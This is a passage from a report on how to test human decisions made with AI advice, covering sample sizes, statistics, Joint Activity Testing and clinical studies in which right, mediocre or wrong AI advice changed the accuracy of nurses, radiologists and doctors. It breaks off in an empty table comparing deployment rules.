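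Sivaraman and colleagues used a model of this kind, with random effects for physicians and cases. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,277 people made 14,789 judgements about whether texts were written by humans or by an AI. Its statistical model includes random effects for each person and each of the 678 texts. It also includes the position of each judgement in the sequence, because people may improve with practice.

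The simple model assumes that wrong advice does the same damage in every failing case. If one wrong label persuades almost everyone and another persuades nobody, the model will still treat a large number of answers as precise evidence about wrong labels in general, so its confidence interval will be too narrow. Statisticians deal with this by letting the AI's effect vary between people and between cases (random slopes). But three or four failing cases are too few to estimate how much the effect varies, so testers should show the result for each case separately.

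### When people change during the test

The person term also assumes that someone's skill stays the same throughout. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour as people got used to it. They divide the total effect of an AI on an experienced user into an immediate effect, which occurs at first use, and a habituation effect, which builds up with use. If the immediate effect is a gain of five points and habituation later lowers performance by eight, a short test would find only the gain, although experienced users end up three points worse than if they had never had the AI.

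Some trials, such as the Copenhagen dispatch trial, show or hide the AI's advice at random from one case to the next, so even the "unaided" decisions come from people who are already used to the AI. Wang and Baiocchi recommend that some participants always have the AI, some never have it, and others start or stop using it at staggered times. To detect habituation, testers need to let the AI's effect change over the sequence of cases, because a term for practice in the statistical model covers only changes that happen equally with and without the AI.

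### How many decisions a test needs

To estimate people's accuracy in failing cases to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, testers need about 96 independent decisions:

*1.96² × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 96*

The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence level. The 0.5 is the most cautious guess at the true accuracy, because results vary most when people are right half the time. If the AI fails in 5% of cases and testers sample cases at random, they need 96 ÷ 0.05 = 1,920 decisions to get 96 on cases where the AI fails. An enriched test set can provide those 96 directly.

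Decisions by the same person are not independent. If each participant judges three failing cases and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.2 (0 means unrelated, 1 means always the same), the number of decisions needed rises by a factor of 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.4. The study then needs about 135 decisions, from 45 people, instead of 96.

Even 135 decisions give only one accuracy figure. The AI's effect is the difference between two such figures, and estimating it to within 10 points takes about 192 independent decisions with the AI and another 192 without. Comparing the effect when the AI fails with the effect when it succeeds involves four figures and takes about 384 decisions for each, or 1,536 in total. Having the same people judge cases both with and without the AI can reduce these numbers considerably. Many tests will still be too small to measure the difference between the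 two effects precisely, and finding "no significant difference" in such a test is weak evidence of safety.

Testers can estimate in advance how large an effect they are likely to detect. Sivaraman and colleagues aimed for 250 physicians, which gave them more than an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.8 or higher in at least one group, for correlations from 0.1 to 0.4. For a right-or-wrong outcome, an odds ratio of 1.8 would raise accuracy from 50% to about 64%. A smaller but still important effect could easily go undetected.

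Measuring very rare errors requires even larger tests. If testers observe no severe errors in 300 independent decisions, the result rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates, because at a true rate of 1% the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Dividing three by the number of decisions approximates this upper bound, so showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 decisions without a severe error. If the 300 decisions came from 100 people making three each, with a correlation of 0.2 between decisions by the same person, they would provide about as much information as 214 independent ones, and the bound would rise to about 1.4%.

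Enriching the test with cases where the AI fails can greatly lower the bound on the overall rate of severe errors. If all 300 independent decisions were on such cases, the 1% bound would apply only to them. If they make up 5% of ordinary cases, and severe errors occur nowhere else, the bound on the overall rate is 0.05%. This assumes that the failures in the test are representative of those people will meet in use.

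### Hundreds of people and ten cases

That assumption is hard to defend when a test has few cases. The nurse experiment produced up to 4,620 decisions, but these came from 462 participants and only ten patient cases. Earlier projects by the same laboratory mostly had 20 to 30 participants. Mike Rayo, one of the researchers, said the larger number gives them high confidence in their findings, according to Ohio State University. That confidence is justified for how nursing students react to the AI's advice on those ten patients, but much less so for how they would react to other failures of the AI.

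The formula for three answers per person also works for many answers per case. If the correlation between different people's answers on the same case is 0.2, 100 participants judging the same ten cases give 1,000 decisions, which are worth about 48 independent ones for estimating accuracy on new cases. With 462 participants, the 4,620 decisions are worth about 50. Adding more people cannot raise this number above 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50. If the 462 participants each judged ten cases drawn from a pool of 200, their decisions would be worth about 850, ignoring the correlation within each person's answers.

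Showing the same cases with and without the AI removes differences in how hard the cases are, but wrong advice still varies in how persuasive it is from case to case, and testers need to know about that variation. A small set of cases can also miss a whole kind of failure. If one kind accounts for 10% of an AI's failures, ten randomly chosen failing cases will include none of that kind about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). With 45 failing cases, the chance falls to about 1%. *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025), which reports the nurse experiment, makes a range of challenging cases a minimum requirement for testing. Recruiting more nurses does not help to meet that requirement.

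Some tests have far more cases than people. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), 15 readers shared 45 cases in each clinical scenario. Each reader judged three cases unaided and three with each of two AI systems, and a different reader judged each case under each condition. This design covers more kinds of case, but with only one answer per case and condition, it can't show whether a bad result on a particular case came from the AI or the reader. *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) calculated that, to show that software judged scan images about as well as people did, four readers would have to judge at least 640 cases, with no case judged by more than one reader.

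Participants can each judge 160 cases when a judgement takes seconds, but not when they have to work through a patient's history. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024) describes the same conflict in defence, where most AI needs many test points and people can get through only a few. When time is limited, testers should usually give each participant a different random selection from a large pool of cases. The main drawback is that experts have to write and label the pool.

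### Small groups, many comparisons and chance

If people are right in 3 of 10 decisions in a small stratum, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 7% to 65%. Merging the stratum with a larger one would narrow the interval but could hide a severe failure. It is better to keep the stratum separate, report "3 of 10", and collect more cases of that kind.

Small groups also produce patterns that look meaningful. In the voice-box study, the gain in accuracy ranged from 13.3 points among trainees to 3.3 among chief physicians. This spread doesn't establish that only junior doctors need the AI. When the researchers compared less experienced with more experienced readers, the interaction odds ratio was 0.90, with an interval from 0.57 to 1.42. The data are compatible with no difference or a moderate one in either direction.

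The more comparisons testers make, the more false findings they should expect. If an AI has no effect in any of 20 independent comparisons, the chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The Holm method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those declared significant. *FOCUS* (2026), which tested an AI for examining brain tissue during surgery, applied the Benjamini–Hochberg method separately within each group of related comparisons.

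Correcting for multiple comparisons can change a conclusion. When doctors in the voice-box study disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in 39.2% of assessments where it was right and 30.2% where it was wrong. The interval for the odds ratio (1.01 to 3.27) just excludes 1, which suggests the doctors could tell good advice from bad. But after the Holm correction the p-value was 0.147, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

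In a safety test, a strict correction for multiple comparisons makes it easier to dismiss real harm. Testers can limit this by naming one or two main comparisons in advance, such as the AI's effect in cases where it fails and the interaction between AI assistance and AI performance, and treating the rest as suggestions for further tests. A large estimated harm that is not statistically significant after correction is a reason to collect more data.

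Chance also makes bad cases appear to improve. Suppose people have a 70% chance of being right on each of 50 cases, and ten people judge each one. Two or three cases will probably end up with four or fewer right answers by luck. If a designer changes the display to fix those cases and tests them again, average accuracy on them will return to about 70% even if the change did nothing. Testers can detect this effect, called regression to the mean, by randomly assigning some people in the second test to the old display, because it will raise accuracy about equally with both displays.

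A mixed-effects model pulls extreme results from small groups towards the average. This usually makes the estimates more accurate, but it can also make one truly dangerous case look ordinary. Testers should therefore publish the raw counts for each case alongside the model's estimates.

### The graphs used in Joint Activity Testing

Joint Activity Testing plots how well people and AI perform together as cases get harder. Researchers at Ohio State University's Cognitive Systems Engineering Laboratory (CSEL) developed it in 2020. They had applied it in four domains by October 2021, according to CSEL's *Joint Activity Testing*. An early paper on the method, cited in Morey and Rayo's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, calls the graphs "extensibility plots".

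The name comes from David Woods's idea of graceful extensibility. Surfing Complexity's *dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021) defines this as a system's ability to stretch when surprises push it to its limits, and contrasts it with brittleness, a sudden collapse at those limits. *Stress-Strain Plots as a Basis for Assessing System Resilience* (2016) takes a similar idea from engineering, where a graph shows how far a structure stretches as the load increases.

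In a Joint Activity Testing graph, the horizontal axis is the level of challenge and the vertical axis is joint performance. Each line represents one condition, such as nurses alone or nurses with a particular tool. Here are invented accuracy figures for two tools:

| Level of challenge | Nurses alone | With tool A | With tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 98% | 94% |
| 2 | 85% | 97% | 91% |
| 3 | 80% | 95% | 87% |
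| 4 | 75% | 55% | 80% |
| 5 | 70% | 30% | 72% |

Tool A is better in the easier cases, but its line drops below that of unaided nurses between levels 3 and 4. Tool B helps less in the easier cases, and its line declines gradually. If most ordinary cases are at levels 1 to 3, tool A could have the higher average.

*Brittle System Analysis* suggests measuring brittleness as performance within a system's tolerance divided by performance beyond it. If the tolerance ends after level 3, the ratio of the two averages is 2.3 for tool A (96.7 ÷ 42.5) and 1.2 for tool B (90.7 ÷ 76). The ratio is useless without the overall accuracy, because a tool with which nurses were right 40% of the time at every level would score a perfect 1.

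As with strata, testers have to rank the test conditions by how challenging they are before seeing people's decisions, for example by how misleading the AI's advice is. A single ranking may not be enough, because misleading advice, staff shortages and constant alarms are different kinds of challenge and may be worse in combination.

### Predicting beyond the tested cases

Morey and Rayo write that they designed the method to help testers anticipate how people and machines will respond to untested scenarios. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, which presents the method to potential commercial users, goes further, listing "predictions beyond test conditions" among its benefits. Neither description gives figures for how accurate such predictions have been.

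The aim is reasonable, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) also calls for testing that prepares people and AI for abnormal situations beyond what the AI can handle. But extending a line beyond the tested range assumes that the trend continues, so it works worst for a sudden collapse, which is what testers most want to predict. If testers had stopped at level 3, a straight line through tool A's results would have predicted about 94% accuracy at level 4 and 92% at level 5. The figures in the table are 55% and 30%.

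Simulations suggest that even small changes of setting can make predictions wrong. In *Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting*, Singh and Szajnfarber modelled troops crossing a minefield behind an unmanned vehicle. An AI could check a stretch of road for mines in one minute, while a human expert took 30. With the AI alone, the troops crossed in 75.6 minutes on average but hit at least one mine in a fifth of runs. When a human could take over the AI's least certain checks, the crossing took 101.8 minutes and the troops hit no mines. With humans alone, they also hit no mines but took far longer.

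*A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025), a later study with more ways of dividing the tasks, found that combined performance did not always fall between that of humans alone and AI alone. When the researchers enlarged the map but kept the density of explosives and the confidence of humans and AI the same, some arrangements performed much better or worse relative to the others than before. A tester who had compared the arrangements only on the small map could have chosen the wrong one for the large map.

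One possible reason is that a larger map means more decisions in a row. In one simulated arrangement, the human demands less confidence from the AI after each correct decision and more after hitting an explosive, so trust has more time to build up on a longer route. *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, a dissertation based on the same simulation, found that some arrangements were sensitive to changes in trust.

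The simulation shows that performance can shift sharply with a variable that nobody would have placed on the challenge axis. It is not a direct test of Joint Activity Testing. Its simulated people followed rules that the researchers wrote, and real people may adapt more smoothly or notice that the setting has changed. In AI Frontiers, the Ohio State researchers are more cautious than the commercial description and write that every test will miss some vulnerabilities.

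Testers can check the predictions by setting aside the hardest cases, predicting their results from the rest, and then running them. They should do the same with a changed setting, such as a busier ward or a longer shift. Until a method has passed such checks in a particular kind of work, a line that declines gently within the tested range is a good reason to test harder cases, but not to assume that people will cope with them.

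## What tests have found when the AI is right, mediocre or wrong

In the nurse experiment by Morey, Rayo and Woods, the worst predictions did more harm than the best ones did good. The 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care cases, each shown on a display of the patient's vital signs, lab results and other details. Some cases came with no AI help. Others included the AI's predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, annotations highlighting relevant data, or both. Participants rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10.

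AI Frontiers reports that nurses did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

A loss of more than 100% sounds impossible, but it makes sense on the scale the researchers used. They measured how well nurses distinguished emergency patients from the rest, and expressed each change as a percentage of how well nurses did this without AI. Suppose that unaided nurses rate their concern at 7 for emergency patients and 3 for the others, a gap of 4 points. These invented ratings show what the percentages would then mean:

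| Nurses' performance | Concern for emergency patients | Concern for other patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 7.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 60% better | 8.2 | 1.8 | 6.4 |
| 100% worse | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 120% worse | 4.6 | 5.4 | −0.8 |

At a loss of 100%, nurses can no longer tell patients in danger from patients who are fine. Above 100%, they worry more about the patients who are fine.

The percentages also depend on the size of the unaided gap. If that gap had been only 1 point, a loss of 120% would be a change of 1.2 points, so the figures can't be compared directly with changes in accuracy from other studies. A change in rating also may not change the decision, since a nurse whose concern drops from 7 to 4.6 might still go and look at the patient.

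Adding the annotations to the percentage made no significant difference. On their own, the annotations both helped and hurt, as the percentage did, but less strongly. The percentage appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo told Ohio State University that it "roundly overwhelmed" any effect the annotations had. Nurses followed misleading predictions even when the annotated data did not support them. This is evidence against assuming that people will catch an error if the display also contains the information they need to catch it.

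Morey, Rayo and Woods write that the nurses did not reliably recognise when predictions were right or wrong. They conclude that the predictions changed how nurses thought about the patients, and that nurses were neither making too little effort nor deliberately leaving the decision to the AI. The ratings are good evidence that nurses' judgements followed the predictions, but weaker evidence of why. A nurse who barely looked at the vital signs could give the same rating as one who studied them and was persuaded by the red bar.

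### Wounds and X-rays

A study of wound care found that AI recommendations had opposite effects depending on whether they were right, and these effects almost cancelled out in the average. In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026), 223 physicians and nurses assessed images of wounds for maceration, in which moisture softens and damages the skin. They first judged images without AI, then judged images with a recommendation from a neural network, which was sometimes wrong. Overall, it was unclear whether introducing the AI made a difference. But right recommendations were strongly associated with right decisions (an odds ratio of 10), and wrong ones with wrong decisions. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, wrong recommendations reduced accuracy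 significantly below its level without AI.

Both publications interpret the odds ratio to mean that a right decision was ten times as likely, which overstates the effect. The ratio appears to compare decisions after right and wrong advice. If clinicians were right 30% of the time after wrong advice, ten times the odds would make them right about 81% of the time after right advice, which is a very large difference but less than a threefold one.

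There is also some doubt about which recommendations were wrong. In Busch, Kücking and Hübner's *Potentials and Pitfalls of AI in Wound Care*, clinicians agreed only moderately on maceration (a kappa of 0.39), so some participants who "wrongly" followed the AI may have made a judgement that many specialists would share.

In radiography, wrong advice lowered accuracy less than right advice raised it. Participants in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* interpreted images before and after seeing the AI's verdict and a heatmap of the image areas that led to it. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Asking for a first judgement, as this and other tests do, may understate the harm.

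### Wrong prompts on mammograms

Researchers have spent more than 20 years studying wrong computer advice in breast cancer screening. The older software places marks, called prompts, on features of a mammogram that might be cancer. *Automation Bias in Medical Decision Making* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) examined cases in which the software missed a cancer and sometimes marked a different part of the image.

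In one experiment, 20 readers judged 60 sets of mammograms with prompts from software. Half the sets contained cancer, and the software had processed half of those cancers wrongly. Another 19 readers later judged the same sets without prompts. The readers with prompts found significantly fewer of the cancers, and the difference was greatest for the cancers the software had missed. The researchers did not assign readers at random, so the groups may have differed in skill, but a general difference in skill would not easily explain why the gap was widest for those cancers.

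People can treat the lack of a prompt as advice. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, an article on automated decisions in European law, describes readers who were unsure about a mammogram and took the absence of prompts as reassurance that the woman needed no further examination. Karraz and Shahin call this AI omission trust.

A newer experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues, produced some of the largest effects in this literature. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. They saw suggested ratings, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had made up. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

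| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | −59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | −56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | −36.8 points |

The comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, not between working with and without AI. Part of each difference is therefore due to radiologists missing the help of a right suggestion, and the rest is harm from the wrong one. The harm was probably substantial, because even inexperienced radiologists would be unlikely to rate only one mammogram in five correctly on their own.

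### Wrong advice from language models

Randomised trials have begun to test how doctors respond to errors from language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

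That figure probably understates the effect of wrong advice. If all six cases count equally toward the score, and both groups did equally well on the three with sound advice, the entire loss came from the other three cases, where it averaged about 28 points. The loss would be larger among doctors who read the wrong advice, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the misled doctors did worse than they would have alone.

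In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose illnesses the researchers had chosen because they were hard to diagnose. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and produced possible diagnoses, but the doctors saw them in only some of the consultations. From the rest, the researchers could count how often doctors reached the AI's wrong diagnosis without seeing it.

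When the AI was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestions put a matching diagnosis first in 55.8% of consultations, compared with 38.8% for doctors who did not see them. About 70% of the matches (38.8 ÷ 55.8) would therefore probably have happened anyway. An evaluator without that comparison could have attributed all of them to over-reliance. The 17-point difference between the groups might reflect harm from the AI or chance (p = 0.09).

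The assistant raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's list of up to three diagnoses included a correct one, from 62.3% to 74.6%. The benefit was less certain for the diagnosis that doctors put first, which was correct in 47.8% of consultations without the assistant and 57% with it (p = 0.08). Medsys AI, which developed the assistant, appears among the study authors' affiliations. The doctors working alone could not look anything up, which they could do in a real clinic, so the benefit may be smaller in practice.

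In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers again planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. To warn doctors about possible errors, they also showed one group the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the gain is averaged over sound and flawed advice, it doesn't show whether the doctors rejected more errors, accepted more good advice, or both. The traffic light could also turn green on flawed advice if the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT-5.1.

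In the two trials with planted errors, the researchers controlled how often the advice was wrong, so the results mainly concern how doctors react to a plausible mistake. Models newer than those tested will make fewer errors, so doctors will face such mistakes less often.

### When people reject good advice

Failing to use correct advice can be a bigger problem than following wrong advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams with AI systems. On some questions, the human players agreed on an answer, saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. Teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to correct a wrong answer with the AI's help, and the AI's advice led them into error 1.7% of the time.

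Both rates are far below those in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, where people ignored about two thirds of the advice that would have corrected them. Studies define these rates differently, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Another likely reason is that quiz players can often recognise a right answer they couldn't recall. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence and the other answered nitrogen with 87%. A player can count the elements to see that nitrogen is right, but a nurse has no similarly quick way to check a "low risk" label. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify.

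Under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one of the AIs repeated the team's own wrong answer. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and found that highly skilled teams were especially prone to it. But it is often sensible to trust two matching answers over one different answer, and the confidence scores were little help, since choosing by confidence when humans and AI disagreed was hardly better than chance. Testers who plan to show people advice from several AIs should include cases where one of them agrees with a common human mistake.

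The tournament also tested whether people would let an AI act without checking its answer first. On some questions, an AI teammate could buzz in and answer for the whole team unless the players had muted it. One AI interrupted a question about a figure in a multicoloured hat to answer "Willy Wonka". The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on. However, 73% of the muting decisions came later than ideal, often after the AI had already lost the team points.

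### When automation stops working

Automation researchers have long studied the related question of how people cope when a machine that does part of their job suddenly stops. They expect that the more a machine does, the better people will perform while it works and the worse they will perform when it breaks down. They call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls farther.

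The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation). Software that only highlights abnormal vital signs has a lower degree of automation than software that also recommends a treatment. A higher degree of automation went with better routine performance (a correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1) but worse performance after a breakdown (−0.34). The gap between the two correlations was much wider in experiments that compared software that analyses information with software that chooses an action (0.68 and −0.90), but the −0.90 comes from only two experiments.

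In these experiments, the automation failed completely and people had to do the task by hand. They could usually tell that something had gone wrong, but they had trouble taking over a task they had stopped following closely. By contrast, a nurse who sees a wrong "low risk" label still has her skills and the patient's chart, but no sign that anything has failed and so no obvious reason to use them. The meta-analysis therefore supports the general idea that more help with routine work can leave people performing worse when the automation fails, but it doesn't show how they will respond to a wrong recommendation.

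It is also uncertain whether the effect occurs among experts in complex workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments included anyone other than students, and that in one of those four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. Only one of the four, an experiment with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no relationship between that performance and the degree of automation. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own simulator study of licensed nuclear plant operators, more automation did not improve routine performance, but it made the operators more aware of what was happening in the plant.

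*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) then tested the theory with expert operators in a full-scale simulator and reported no trade-off. Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect. The earlier summary of the nuclear operators' results gives this objection some support, because it contains no figure for performance after a breakdown, and a study without that figure can't show whether experts cope well when automation fails. But supporters of the lumberjack effect have hardly any evidence from experts either, so a hospital or power plant should not assume that the result for students applies to its staff.

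### Comparing the sizes of the effects

Studies that measured people with and without AI advice, and separated right advice from wrong, mostly agree on the direction of the effects. They differ a great deal on the size. The last column of this table shows how often the AI would have to be wrong for its average benefit to disappear, which is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss:

| Test | Change when the AI is right | Change when the AI is wrong | Share of wrong advice at which the average benefit disappears |
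|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses, with the most correct and most misleading predictions | +53% to +67% | −96% to −120% | 36% |
| Ten datasets pooled by Berger and colleagues | +5.5 points | −5.3 points | 51% |
| Doctors classifying voice-box diseases | +14.7 points | −8.7 points | 63% |
| *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* | +13.4 points | −4.8 points | 74% |

The nurses' figures are relative to their unaided performance, while the other figures are percentage points of accuracy. The values in the last column are still comparable because they depend only on the ratio of gain to loss. The calculation assumes that people would react the same way however often the AI failed, which is unlikely at such high failure rates. For the nurses, it also treats every prediction as either the best or the worst.

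Few organisations would consider buying an AI that is wrong in a third of cases. At more realistic error rates, the average result would be better with the AI than without it in all of these tests, including the one where its errors did the most harm.

The losses differ in size partly because wrong AI output can lower people's accuracy only on cases they would have got right on their own. In the nurse experiment, the nurses often judged correctly without help, so misleading predictions could make them much less accurate. The doctors who classified voice-box diseases had less accuracy to lose, because they were usually wrong on the cases the AI got wrong even before they saw its output.

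A meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people were better than the AI at a task, people and AI together did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations. The first result might seem to contradict the nurse experiment, where the nurses were better than the AI in many cases and did worse with its help in exactly those cases.

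The two results are compatible because Vaccaro and colleagues compared whole tasks. Someone who is generally better than an AI at identifying birds may know that she is and rely mostly on her own judgement. The nurses were better than the AI only on some patients and had no reliable way of knowing which. A hospital therefore can't use the meta-analysis to argue that its staff will overrule the AI whenever they know better. The meta-analysis also averages over right and wrong advice, so it can't measure the harm done when the AI is wrong. Its results varied greatly between experiments, and it covers only experiments published up to June 2023, before most research on current language models.

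### What mediocre advice does

There is much less evidence on cases where the AI struggles, because most of these studies label advice only as right or wrong. The nurse experiment used predictions of varying quality, but AI Frontiers gives figures only for the best and the worst. If the effect declined in a straight line between them, predictions would start to do harm about a third of the way down from the best, and those halfway down would make nurses' judgement about 24% worse than with no AI. But nurses might ignore a prediction close to 50%, so mediocre predictions would do little harm. Testers need results from the middle of the range to find out which is true.

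Xu, Dahmani and colleagues' *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. They asked the AI model GPT-5-mini nearly 1,900 questions on subjects from science to detecting deception, and selected those it was least confident about. Online workers answered these either alone or after seeing the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 questions in the final analysis, the model was right 37.7% of the time. People were right 28.4% of the time alone and 38.3% with the model's two answers.

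Participants' accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model answered correctly (p = 0.006) and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong (p = 0.213). Xu and colleagues interpret the smaller gain as over-reliance, but accuracy did not fall when the model was wrong, so the result is better described as a lack of benefit. People who are right only 28% of the time have few right answers to give up. Participants also saw two suggestions, and the second was sometimes right when the first was wrong.

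The researchers learned more about how mediocre advice works from reading individual answers. An almost right suggestion could help, because people found it easier to correct one than to start from nothing. A suggestion could also narrow a long text down to a claim that people could check. But on tedious questions, people used wrong suggestions to avoid doing the work. They also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. Partly right advice therefore seems most useful when people still have a reason to check it and can do so easily.

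The results changed when Xu and colleagues tried a different form of help, in which the model split each question into smaller ones and passed the parts it was unsure of to people. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts but fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. Neither figure is precise, because each comes from a small number of questions (no more than 15 for science). Even so, a design that helps with one kind of question the model struggles with could fail badly on another.

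An AI could in principle reduce the problem by warning people when its answer is likely to be wrong. This requires the AI to be less confident when it is wrong, and people to heed its warnings. Across all the questions, GPT-5-mini was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the questions about deception, its confidence gave no indication of whether its answer was correct. The Swedish dispatch staff described earlier followed low-confidence advice almost as often as high-confidence advice.

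### Whether expertise protects people

In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than less experienced ones, but they still gave wrong ratings in more than half of those cases. In the radiography study, students were worse at rejecting wrong advice, which reduced their accuracy by 9.6 points, twice the loss for all participants. Right advice raised their accuracy by 13.0 points, about as much as it did for everyone.

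Skill at the particular task seems to matter more than years in the job. Busch and colleagues report that clinicians were more likely to accept wrong advice about wounds if they had done poorly without AI, lacked certified training in wound care, or thought the system was very useful. The same research group's results on long experience are mixed. Kücking and colleagues found that people with longer work experience made more accurate decisions, while Busch and colleagues report that total years of experience did not consistently improve accuracy. AI Frontiers warns that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. In the flight-planning experiment, pilots' flying hours had no apparent relationship with their performance.

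A skilled clinician will make more accurate decisions than an unskilled one whether or not the AI affects her, so to show that skill protects people, testers have to compare how much accuracy each group loses when the advice is wrong. The nurse experiment is not strong evidence on this point, because only 12 of its 462 participants were licensed nurses. Most of the students were undergraduates, with varied clinical training but little of the experience that hospitals rely on.

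Expertise also changes how much the AI can help. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of collapsed lungs, cites evidence that AI improves the most junior readers' performance the most, and that inexperienced readers are also the most easily misled. A hospital that gave the tool only to senior doctors would therefore avoid much of the harm but also lose much of the benefit. The study also found that emergency specialists improved a lot on subtle cases, so experts can benefit too.

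Experts may trust their first answer too much, as the strongest quiz teams did. They also have more right answers to lose. Suppose an expert would be right 90% of the time and a novice 50%, and wrong advice makes each of them abandon a third of their right answers. The expert's accuracy falls by 30 points to 60%, while the novice's falls by about 17 points to 33%. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in AI's average effect between types of participant, but experts and novices could still gain and lose in quite different cases.

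Training people to evaluate AI critically might help, but these trials can't show how much. All 44 doctors in the Pakistan trial had completed a 20-hour course, and planted errors still lowered their scores. The trial had no comparison group of untrained doctors, so it is unclear whether the course reduced the effect of those errors.

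## Deciding whether to deploy

A hospital that has measured nurses' decisions in each stratum still has to decide whether to use the tool. If the tool helps in some strata and does harm in others, the hospital needs a rule for combining the results, and different sensible rules can lead to different decisions from the same data.

### Four rules applied to one table

Suppose a hospital has tested three displays for the same AI. One shows the AI's advice as a bold label, one as a small label, and one only when a nurse asks for it. The hospital counts an error as 1 unit of harm in a successful case, 10 in a struggling case and 50 in a failing case. These invented figures show how often nurses are right:

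| Stratum | Share of cases | Harm per error | No AI | Bold label | Small label | Label on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 85% | 1 | 80% | 96% | 92% | 86% |
| Struggling | 10% | 10 | 70% | 80% | 85% | 72% |
| Failing | 5% | 50 | 80% | 40% | 72% | 78% |

An accuracy rule picks the option with the highest average accuracy. An expected-harm rule multiplies the number of errors in each stratum by the harm each one does, adds up the results and picks the option with the lowest total. A margin rule rejects any display that lowers accuracy in any stratum by more than a set amount, here five points, and picks the most accurate remaining option. A worst-cases rule picks the option with the lowest average harm in its most harmful cases, here the worst 5%. Banks use a similar measure, expected shortfall, for investment losses.

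| Measure | No AI | Bold label | Small label | Label on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
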